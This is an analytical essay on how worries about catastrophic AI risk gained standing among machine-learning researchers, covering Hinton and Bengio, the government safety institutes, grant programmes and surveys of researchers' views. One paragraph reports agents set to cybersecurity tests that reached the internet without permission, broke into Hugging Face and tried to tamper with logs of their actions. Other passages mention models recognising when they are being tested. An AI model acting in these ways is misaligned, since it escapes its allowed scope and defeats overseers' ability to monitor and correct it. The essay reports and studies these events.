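Hinton and Bengio were harder for machine-learning researchers to dismiss than Russell had been. Colleagues in Montréal could dismiss Russell because he came from a school of AI research that had lost out to the one Hinton and Bengio led. Hinton and Bengio had helped invent the methods they were now warning about, and many of the field's leaders had trained with them, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and former student of Hinton.

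They also seemed to be speaking against their own interests, since both were casting doubt on their life's work. When Ng made his accusation about large companies, Hinton replied that he had left one to speak freely. He gave up little by leaving, since he was old enough to retire and already famous. Still, neither man was selling a language model. LeCun, quoted by Capacity, said "Don't listen to CEOs" because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". That advice was sensible, but it does not apply to Hinton or Bengio. The claim in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story does not apply to them either.

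Bengio's interests became more complicated in 2025, when he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs and depends on donors who share his concern. LeCun has left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI, so he would benefit if language models turned out to be a dead end.

A change of mind is informative because it suggests that something new persuaded the person. Colleagues learned little from Russell's warnings in 2023, by contrast, because they had already heard most of them from him. However, Swoboda and colleagues report that Gebru questioned the credibility of people who go from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

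### Did colleagues follow?

No study seems to show that other researchers changed their views, topics or publications because of Hinton or Bengio. Surveys give weak evidence against a large effect on opinion, since the median researcher's estimate of the risk was still about 5% in late 2023, some months after Hinton resigned. But the two men may have made people surer of views they already held, or readier to voice them, which would not change the median.

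A later set of interviews offers, at best, suggestive evidence about whether Hinton and Bengio's concern mattered. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed, ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, and the study was not designed to measure the influence of senior scientists.

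University researchers in the sample were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. This is slight evidence against the idea that Hinton and Bengio won over academics, although company staff also see newer systems and have more reason to believe in their products. The two interviewees who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were a postdoc and a doctoral student. One company researcher defended the related word "singularity" while acknowledging that people mock it.

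A better test would compare Hinton's and Bengio's former students and co-authors with researchers of similar age, field and publication record who had never worked with them. Suppose safety papers rose from 2% to 6% of the first group's output between 2022 and 2025, and from 2% to 5% of the second group's. The extra percentage point might be due to personal influence. But the comparison would miss any influence that reached both groups through the newspapers, which may be how most researchers heard about Hinton's concerns.

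The clearest change in research is Bengio's own move from general deep learning to AI safety. A professor of his standing brings students, money and collaborators to whatever he works on.

### The argument from authority

A doctoral student cannot check every claim in her field, so she can reasonably take a warning from Hinton as a reason to look into the subject. It is harder to say how far the warning should change her mind, because experts disagree and often rely on the same evidence.

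Suppose a reader starts by putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She thinks a leading expert is three times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Hinton's warning triples the odds and Bengio's triples them again, to 9 to 19, which is a probability of 32%. If LeCun's dismissal counts equally in the other direction, the odds fall to 3 to 19, or 14%. But Hinton and Bengio are old collaborators who changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same chatbots. If she counts their two warnings as one, LeCun's dismissal offsets it and the probability returns to 5%.

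Knowing how to build neural networks also doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists long after that. LeCun, in remarks to Axios that Capacity later carried, said that AI researchers have a long history of over-optimism about when machines will overtake people. But he himself wrongly predicted in early 2022 that no language model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The objection is therefore a reason to have less confidence in both sides' predictions, but it isn't a reason to assume that the danger is small.

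Hinton and Bengio are more worried about AI than the typical researcher in their field. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, and Bengio once gave about 20% for a catastrophic outcome, well above the survey median. Journalists had good reason to interview them, but a reader who hears mainly from these two will overestimate how worried the average researcher is.

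### From *Science* to the intelligence explosion

In May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", with Bengio and Hinton listed first among its 25 authors. They warned that losing control of autonomous AI systems could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The article appeared in the journal's policy section, so its publication is evidence that the editors thought the subject suitable, not that reviewers had confirmed an experimental result. Krueger was also an author, nine years after his argument with Bengio on the lab's mailing list.

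Seven of the 25 also contributed to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). GovAI, a research organisation that grew out of Bostrom's old institute, released it on 28 September. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

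Chan and colleagues ask what happens if AI systems take over improving AI software. The answer depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and *r* is 1.5.

- Doubling the total effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers.
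- The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 71% of the time.
- Each later doubling is quicker again, so progress accelerates.

If *r* were 0.5, the workforce would grow only 1.4-fold and the next doubling would take 1.4 times as long, so progress would slow down. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

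They acknowledge the uncertainty. The historical data are limited and the models are simplified. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if their experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Some evidence on how much work AI already does comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ three of the authors. But readers can question each of these steps without deciding whether to trust Hinton.

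The section on loss of control describes the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the company and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. LeCun blames people for failing to isolate the agents properly, and says the agents did what they were designed to do (El Destape's *Está delirando*). He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But the agents went well beyond their assigned task, and Bengio worries that isolation will get harder as systems become more capable.

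LeCun also criticised effective altruism and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". Fortune reported on 1 October that LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction. Others can test his argument explaining the attack, unlike the label he applied to Amodei.

The first responses to the September paper came from the press, which relied heavily on Hinton's name. He is the only author Olson (2026) names in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. By November, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, had grown sceptical that the AI safety debate should centre on such an event.

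Academic venues had already begun to take up the subject. Field and colleagues mention a workshop on self-improving AI at the 2026 ICML conference, and *Science* had published an article with "the next intelligence explosion" in its title that March. The critics have been slower to write for journals. Swoboda and colleagues found in 2025 that the press covered them extensively, but that hardly any scholarly publications set out their case systematically. By then, Bengio's argument was easier to find in journals than LeCun's.

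## Did government safety institutes make the subject respectable?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in early November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, recognised in a joint declaration there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed £100 million that April, a month before the extinction statement. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

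### How a government can lend standing to a topic

Suppose a doctoral student wants to study whether an AI system will resist being switched off. Without government interest, she has to persuade her supervisor that the topic deserves a thesis, and she sees few employers outside the AI companies and the safety non-profits. A government institute can offer her supervisor a grant, publish tests she can use and cite, and hire her when she graduates. It also gives the topic an official name, so she can write "loss of control" in an application without sounding eccentric. All of this can help her even if her supervisor doesn't find the argument about extinction convincing.

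In Suchman's terms, the grants and jobs provide pragmatic legitimacy because they serve the interests of the researchers who take them. Cognitive legitimacy takes longer because people have to see the official name many times before they take it for granted.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, says in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it attracted them despite paying less than companies do, and that safety non-profits around the world use its evaluation tools. But those non-profits already cared about the subject, so use by a university laboratory with no previous interest in AI safety would be stronger evidence that the subject had become respectable.

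An official body can also take on the bad reputation of the people it hires and funds. NIST had some trouble of this kind in the first months of its safety institute.

### The House letter and the dispute at NIST

In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about the quality of AI safety research. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not benefited from criticism from outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They also criticised NIST for failing to announce a competitive process for its planned research grants. The press connected this complaint to a possible grant to RAND, a think tank it described as "tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism".

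Most of the letter was about performance. It would be fair to demand peer review and open competition of any field. RAND's ties to effective altruism may well have made the grant more newsworthy, but the objection to awarding money without a competition does not depend on those ties.

At least three of the letter's signatories still supported the institute. Ten weeks after the letter, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte led a request for an additional $10 million to establish it, and Zoe Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). In March the Senate majority leader announced that NIST would get up to $10 million to set up the institute. The legislators apparently thought that weak research was a reason for a measurement agency to get involved.

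Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that protect people's rights. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) also cited the letter to support the view that AI safety methods "are contested and lack scientific validity".

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. The article relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked not to be named, and it did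 not make clear whether they worked at NIST.

If the account is accurate, this was stigma by association, because the employees objected to Christiano's affiliations and not his research. His technical record was strong. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Most chatbots rely on some version of it. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, a forum copy of the government's later announcement, features this work prominently. VentureBeat instead introduced him by his ties to effective altruism, and added that many people considered the movement cult-like.

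Employees may have had other reasons to be unhappy. One source complained that managers had rushed the appointment through without telling anyone, which would annoy staff whoever the candidate was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who spoke on the record, raised a doubt about method. He sympathised with NIST's scientists because they were used to "methodical measurement research" and the government now wanted them to evaluate hypothetical risks. He also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. We cannot tell from two unnamed sources how many employees objected, or which of these reasons mattered to them. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the VentureBeat report "controversial".

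Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, naming him the institute's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024). Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over it. The British taskforce had put him on its advisory board the previous September, alongside Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, apparently without a similar dispute among its staff. The taskforce was only a few months old, whereas NIST's scientists had a long-established reputation to protect.

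### What the new names kept and dropped

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Loss of control remained on the institute's agenda after the change. Five months later, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets researchers two problems. One is to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that do not try. Apart from the mention of security, either problem could have appeared in an alignment paper ten years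 earlier.

Nothing suggests that the institute dropped bias to make room for work on extinction risk, though the change might look like support for the distraction objection because an institute with limited staff stopped working on bias but kept working on rogue AI. The institute also took on fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, and the government explained the change in terms of national security.

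The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary under President Trump, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements, but it was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Loss of control fits this remit badly because the concern is mostly about later systems, whereas evaluators can already test whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent.

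In Washington, the word "safety" had become associated with censorship, a concern unrelated to science fiction or LessWrong. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside had thought the word was becoming more acceptable in machine learning. A label can therefore gain standing among researchers while losing it among politicians, and a university group that depends on federal grants has to consider both audiences.

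CAISI still has some connection with universities. A company called Granted, which sells help with grant applications, described a 2026 plan by the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA for an AI research forum that would involve CAISI and be open only to universities. Grants would range from about $750,000 to $3 million.

### Public money for universities

American public funding for AI safety began before either institute existed. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of academic computer science, invited proposals for a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The programme's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funded much of what Open Philanthropy recommended. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on an effective altruism forum, mentions a year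 of negotiation, so the talks must have started well before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

The partners described the programme differently. Open Philanthropy listed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents the problem as one of reliability in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. NSF included "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, and the robot that keeps reshelving one parcel is an example. A specialist in self-driving cars could apply without having heard of alignment, though anyone who had read about it would recognise the problem.

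NSF set demanding conditions:

- Applicants had to define safety precisely, either mathematically or empirically, and explain how they would test whether a system met the definition.
- Applicants for the larger grants, of up to $1.5 million, had to plan experiments on an actual system. NSF returned their proposals unreviewed if they did not.
- NSF did not accept work that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better performance.

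NSF also limited its partners' role. It ran the peer review and made the funding decisions, while the two philanthropies could only observe and read the proposals and anonymous reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Grant recipients had to acknowledge both NSF's and the philanthropies' money in their publications, and NSF shared their progress reports with both partners. A professor could therefore take money that came partly from effective altruists after a review run by the same agency that funded her colleagues' work on databases. A colleague who noticed the acknowledgement might still think less of her, but only if he believed NSF's reviewers had been fooled.

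The British institute has run several programmes of its own. The university counts below are tallied from the funders' lists of recipients, and the £4 million is an estimate by Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The other figures come from the funders' announcements.

| Programme | Money awarded | Applications | Projects | University recipients |
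|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US), first awards | $10.9 million | Not announced | 11 | 15 universities |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | About £4 million | Over 300 | 20 | 17 projects include a university |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | Number not announced |

All the American projects went to universities or their research institutes, but few of them were about loss of control. Most of the eleven projects that NSF announced concern robots, vehicles, power systems or the reliability of reinforcement learning. Two deal directly with AI that generates text or other content, including a Harvard project on the safety of such AI in the "near and long term". NSF made "AI safety" a respectable heading for a grant, but much of the work it funded under that heading was already respectable, since engineers had worked on safe control systems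 for decades.

The same is true of the first large British programme. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist in a process led by two national research funders, and the AI Security Institute chose the winners. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists winning projects that were to study topics including disinformation during emergencies, the privacy of smart glasses and other wearable devices, and the use of AI in judicial decisions. A few were to study how AI agents compete or collude, which is closer to catastrophic risk. The institute also has a Challenge Fund, which offers academics and non-profits grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

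The Alignment Project is a much better test because it is plainly about alignment. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Researchers who disliked the association with effective altruism now had another large source of funding.

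In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it had received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training easier to predict. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an academic centre in Tübingen, is using its grant to employ five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

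Stanford's MS&E department announced in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* that Professor Ben Van Roy will model how training can produce a misaligned system "that poses catastrophic risk". The department would probably have chosen other words if it had expected colleagues elsewhere to laugh. But the phrase may have come from the proposal, since applicants learn to use their funder's language.

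The more than 800 applications are also hard to interpret. They show that hundreds of researchers were willing to put their names to work on alignment, at least in applications that reviewers would see. But researchers in most fields apply for money when it is available, and grants of up to £1 million, with free computing power, would have attracted many people who considered the topic merely acceptable.

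Comparing the 60 winners with the 41 applicants who reached the last stage but got no grant could help show whether the interest lasts. If 45 of the winners (75%) were still publishing on alignment in 2029, after most of the grants have ended, compared with 15 of the unsuccessful finalists (37%), that would suggest the money had changed what people worked on. If the figures were 75% and 70%, most of the winners would probably have worked on alignment anyway. The winners may have been somewhat stronger to begin with, so an analyst would do best to compare applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the funding cutoff.

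Governments share the cost of the fund with AI companies and several philanthropies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and the Canadian and Australian governments. An academic who worries about the influence of AI companies may find the fund's money no easier to accept than a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Most of the people who oversee it are academics. Five of the seven advisers listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* hold university posts, including Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner in cryptography. The advisers also include Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and Bengio, whose own non-profit, LawZero, won one of the grants. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, so Bengio may not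 have influenced the decision, but the overlap will not reassure anyone who thinks the field is too small and close-knit.

The funding conditions are stricter than academics are used to. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This suits a programme of experiments better than a theoretical project that may produce nothing for a year.

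The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A two-year grant is enough to employ a postdoctoral researcher, but a student deciding whether to spend a career on alignment needs to know that funding will last longer than that.

### The International AI Safety Report

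The governments at Bletchley also agreed to commission a review of the scientific evidence, loosely modelled on government-commissioned reviews of climate change. The British government asked Bengio to chair it, and the British institute provided the secretariat. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100.

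Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the panel that advised on the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They did not nominate its writers, Bengio and a group of specialists, who had the final say over the content. Governments therefore vouched for the process without agreeing to every sentence. The arrangement for 2026 was similar, though the United States did not endorse that edition.

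The International AI Safety Report of 2025 listed loss of control as a possible malfunction, alongside unreliable answers and bias. It reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of it, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so serious. The 2026 edition still described experts as divided. It added that systems were getting better at relevant skills, such as working without supervision, and that models could more often distinguish a test from real use.

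The wording treats both those who dismiss the danger and those who are alarmed by it as experts with a view. In the terms of Deephouse and colleagues, it presents loss of control as "debated", which is a real improvement on "illegitimate" but some way short of "accepted". It does not give the size of each group, so a reader cannot tell whether a tenth of experts find the danger implausible or two-thirds do. Critics could also object that the chairman is one of the best-known people on the worried side, although a panel of government nominees would have noticed if he had left out the other side.

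A doctoral student who discusses loss of control in a paper's introduction can now cite a report backed by dozens of governments instead of Bostrom or a forum post. No one seems to have counted how many machine-learning papers cite the report this way.

### The institutes in late 2026

The British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, so it depends on their goodwill. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest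 AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models. If the institute lost access for long, it would have less to offer the researchers who join it partly to study systems that universities cannot get.

The institute's own government regards it highly. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted its directors to a parliamentary committee. They had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

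The institute helped make the subject easier for a prime minister to raise, since he could quote civil servants who test the systems and didn't have to rely on a philosopher or a film. But Burnham also spoke after a year of attacks by AI agents, and he told the committee that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before. He would probably have had to talk about AI even without the institute.

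## Does the way catastrophic risk is presented change how researchers respond?

A student who writes "loss of control" instead of "extinction" in a grant application changes how she presents her research, but may not change the research itself. Hobbhahn thought such choices mattered because academics were more willing to listen when he opened with a technical problem. Only two studies, both small, seem to have tested how researchers react to different presentations of AI risk.

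### Eight introductions to AI safety

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Burns randomly selected researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table gives the introductions' rough rank on each scale, with a range where several scored about the same.

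| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI risk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, post on common arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, short essay on badly specified goals | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
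| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on AI that seeks power | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

On the three scales together, Steinhardt came first, followed by Gates and Bowman, and then Schulman and Russell. Cotra and Carlsmith did worst. Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves. Although Gates and Burns thought highly of the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists, they warned that such pieces may not work well for researchers.

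In their comments, the readers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Several of these complaints apply to both Cotra and Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, were not machine-learning researchers, and argued at length about systems that nobody had built. A reader could have ranked them lower because of their employer, their lack of machine-learning papers, their subject or their style, and the ranking doesn't show which.

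Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, argued that AI systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow. He also defended thought experiments about future systems, so readers evidently did not object to everything philosophical. But the part of his series they read barely mentions existential risk, and a commenter on Gates's post pointed out that a text unrelated to AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's success therefore shows that researchers like a good essay by a respected colleague, but not that a gentle introduction persuades them to worry about extinction.

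Gates's own talk did well, even though it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and Gates was not an AI researcher. This suggests that researchers don't simply dislike the subject. Gates reported what the 97 interviewees had said about AI risk, which showed the audience what their peers thought, and addressed objections that many of them probably shared. Politeness may have helped a little, since the readers probably knew that Gates was also running the survey.

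The order of the texts could also have mattered. Everyone read the same eight in the same suggested order. Carlsmith and Cotra came straight after posts by Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, and may have seemed unusually abstract by comparison. By the time readers reached Gates's talk, they had already spent more than two hours on the subject.

### Liking an argument and believing it

Gates and Burns did not measure whether any of the texts changed readers' minds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), a poll of the American public, shows why high ratings are a poor substitute for measuring this. The pollsters gave each person one of eleven arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and asked them to estimate the danger before and after.

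One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people rated it the third most compelling, presumably because they thought it was a reasonable argument about music, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Respondents apparently read that experts put the danger at around 5%, while the median respondent's initial estimate was 11%. Many therefore had a reason to lower their estimate, and an advocate who cites experts to frighten an audience could reassure it instead.

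Across the whole poll, 65% of respondents gave the same estimate before and after, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The pollsters called their work "small and scrappy", and the public may react differently from researchers. But a researcher could just as easily rate an essay six out of seven without changing their mind.

### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) randomly assigned researchers different readings and asked for their views before and after. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

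Respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, spent up to five minutes on one of four texts, and then rated the statements again:

- **"Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell** summarises the worry about alignment. It is also the essay that Gates and Burns used.
- **"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy**, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is a well-known warning that concentrates on other technologies.
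- **"Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner**, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
- **A WIRED news article** about blocking malicious uses of AI served as the baseline, because it mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and none of the texts had a clear effect. They rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing. The four texts differ in author, age, style and argument, so even if one had clearly done better than the others, it would be unclear which of these differences was responsible.

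Field suggests that the respondents barely changed their views because they already saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but spending five minutes with an article is also a very mild form of persuasion. Gates's interviews lasted up to an hour and let both sides respond to each other. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 24 of the 58 interviewees who were asked said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes, so the share among all interviewees was probably lower.

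Some of Field's respondents also explained what they disliked. One wrote that a text, probably Aschenbrenner's, "smells strongly" of Kurzweil's thinking. The respondent gave a reason beyond this association, which was that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons need not be as intelligent as a brain. Another complained of dramatic storytelling without evidence. A different author's name would not have answered these objections, though it might have softened the reactions.

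### What the respondents believed

Before the reading, most respondents thought catastrophic risk was a proper concern for their field. The table shows average responses on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
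| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% said the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that the field has a duty to consider a danger and that other people exaggerate it. But an advocate who quoted only the 77% and a sceptic who quoted only the 43% would give very different impressions of the same people. People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

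Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the argument that a system has a reason to stay switched on and gain resources whatever its goals.

Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Only 37% knew the term even a little, so at least 14% of respondents accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name. A paper that uses the term without explaining it could needlessly put these readers off, as unexplained jargon could in a paper on any subject.

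Field also found that respondents who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers in the sample both knew the term and worried, and they alone could produce much of the correlation.

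### What a survey of this size could detect

Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the reading, which is about 22 for each text. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for how many people a study needs in each of two groups:

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, δ is the true difference between the groups' averages, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are used because researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding one that does.

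The standard deviations for Field's nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32. With a typical value of 1.2, the formula becomes *n* = 22.6/δ²:

- A difference of one point on the five-point scale needs about 23 people per group.
- A difference of half a point needs about 90.
- A difference of 0.3 needs about 250.

With 22 readers per text, a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Academics and safety researchers differed by less than that, 3.95 against 4.71, on whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A five-minute article would therefore have had to shift academics' views by more than the gap between the two professions for its effect to be reliably detected.

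Each extra comparison between texts increases the chance of a fluke result. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend a stricter significance threshold in such cases. If Field compared each of the other three texts with the WIRED article under the usual correction, the smallest reliably detectable difference would rise to about 1.2 points.

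Measuring people's views before and after the reading reduces the required sample, because an analyst can allow for where each person started. This multiplies *n* in the formula by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.5 across 20 medical trials, which would cut the sample by a quarter. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve it, so detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 130 people per group instead of 250.

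Patients in those trials answered again between a week and two years later. Field's respondents answered again within minutes, so their two sets of answers probably matched more closely than the patients' did. If the correlation was 0.8, a comparison between groups of 22 could have detected a difference of about 0.6 on the nine statements. That is much better than one point, but the comparison would still usually have missed an effect of 0.3.

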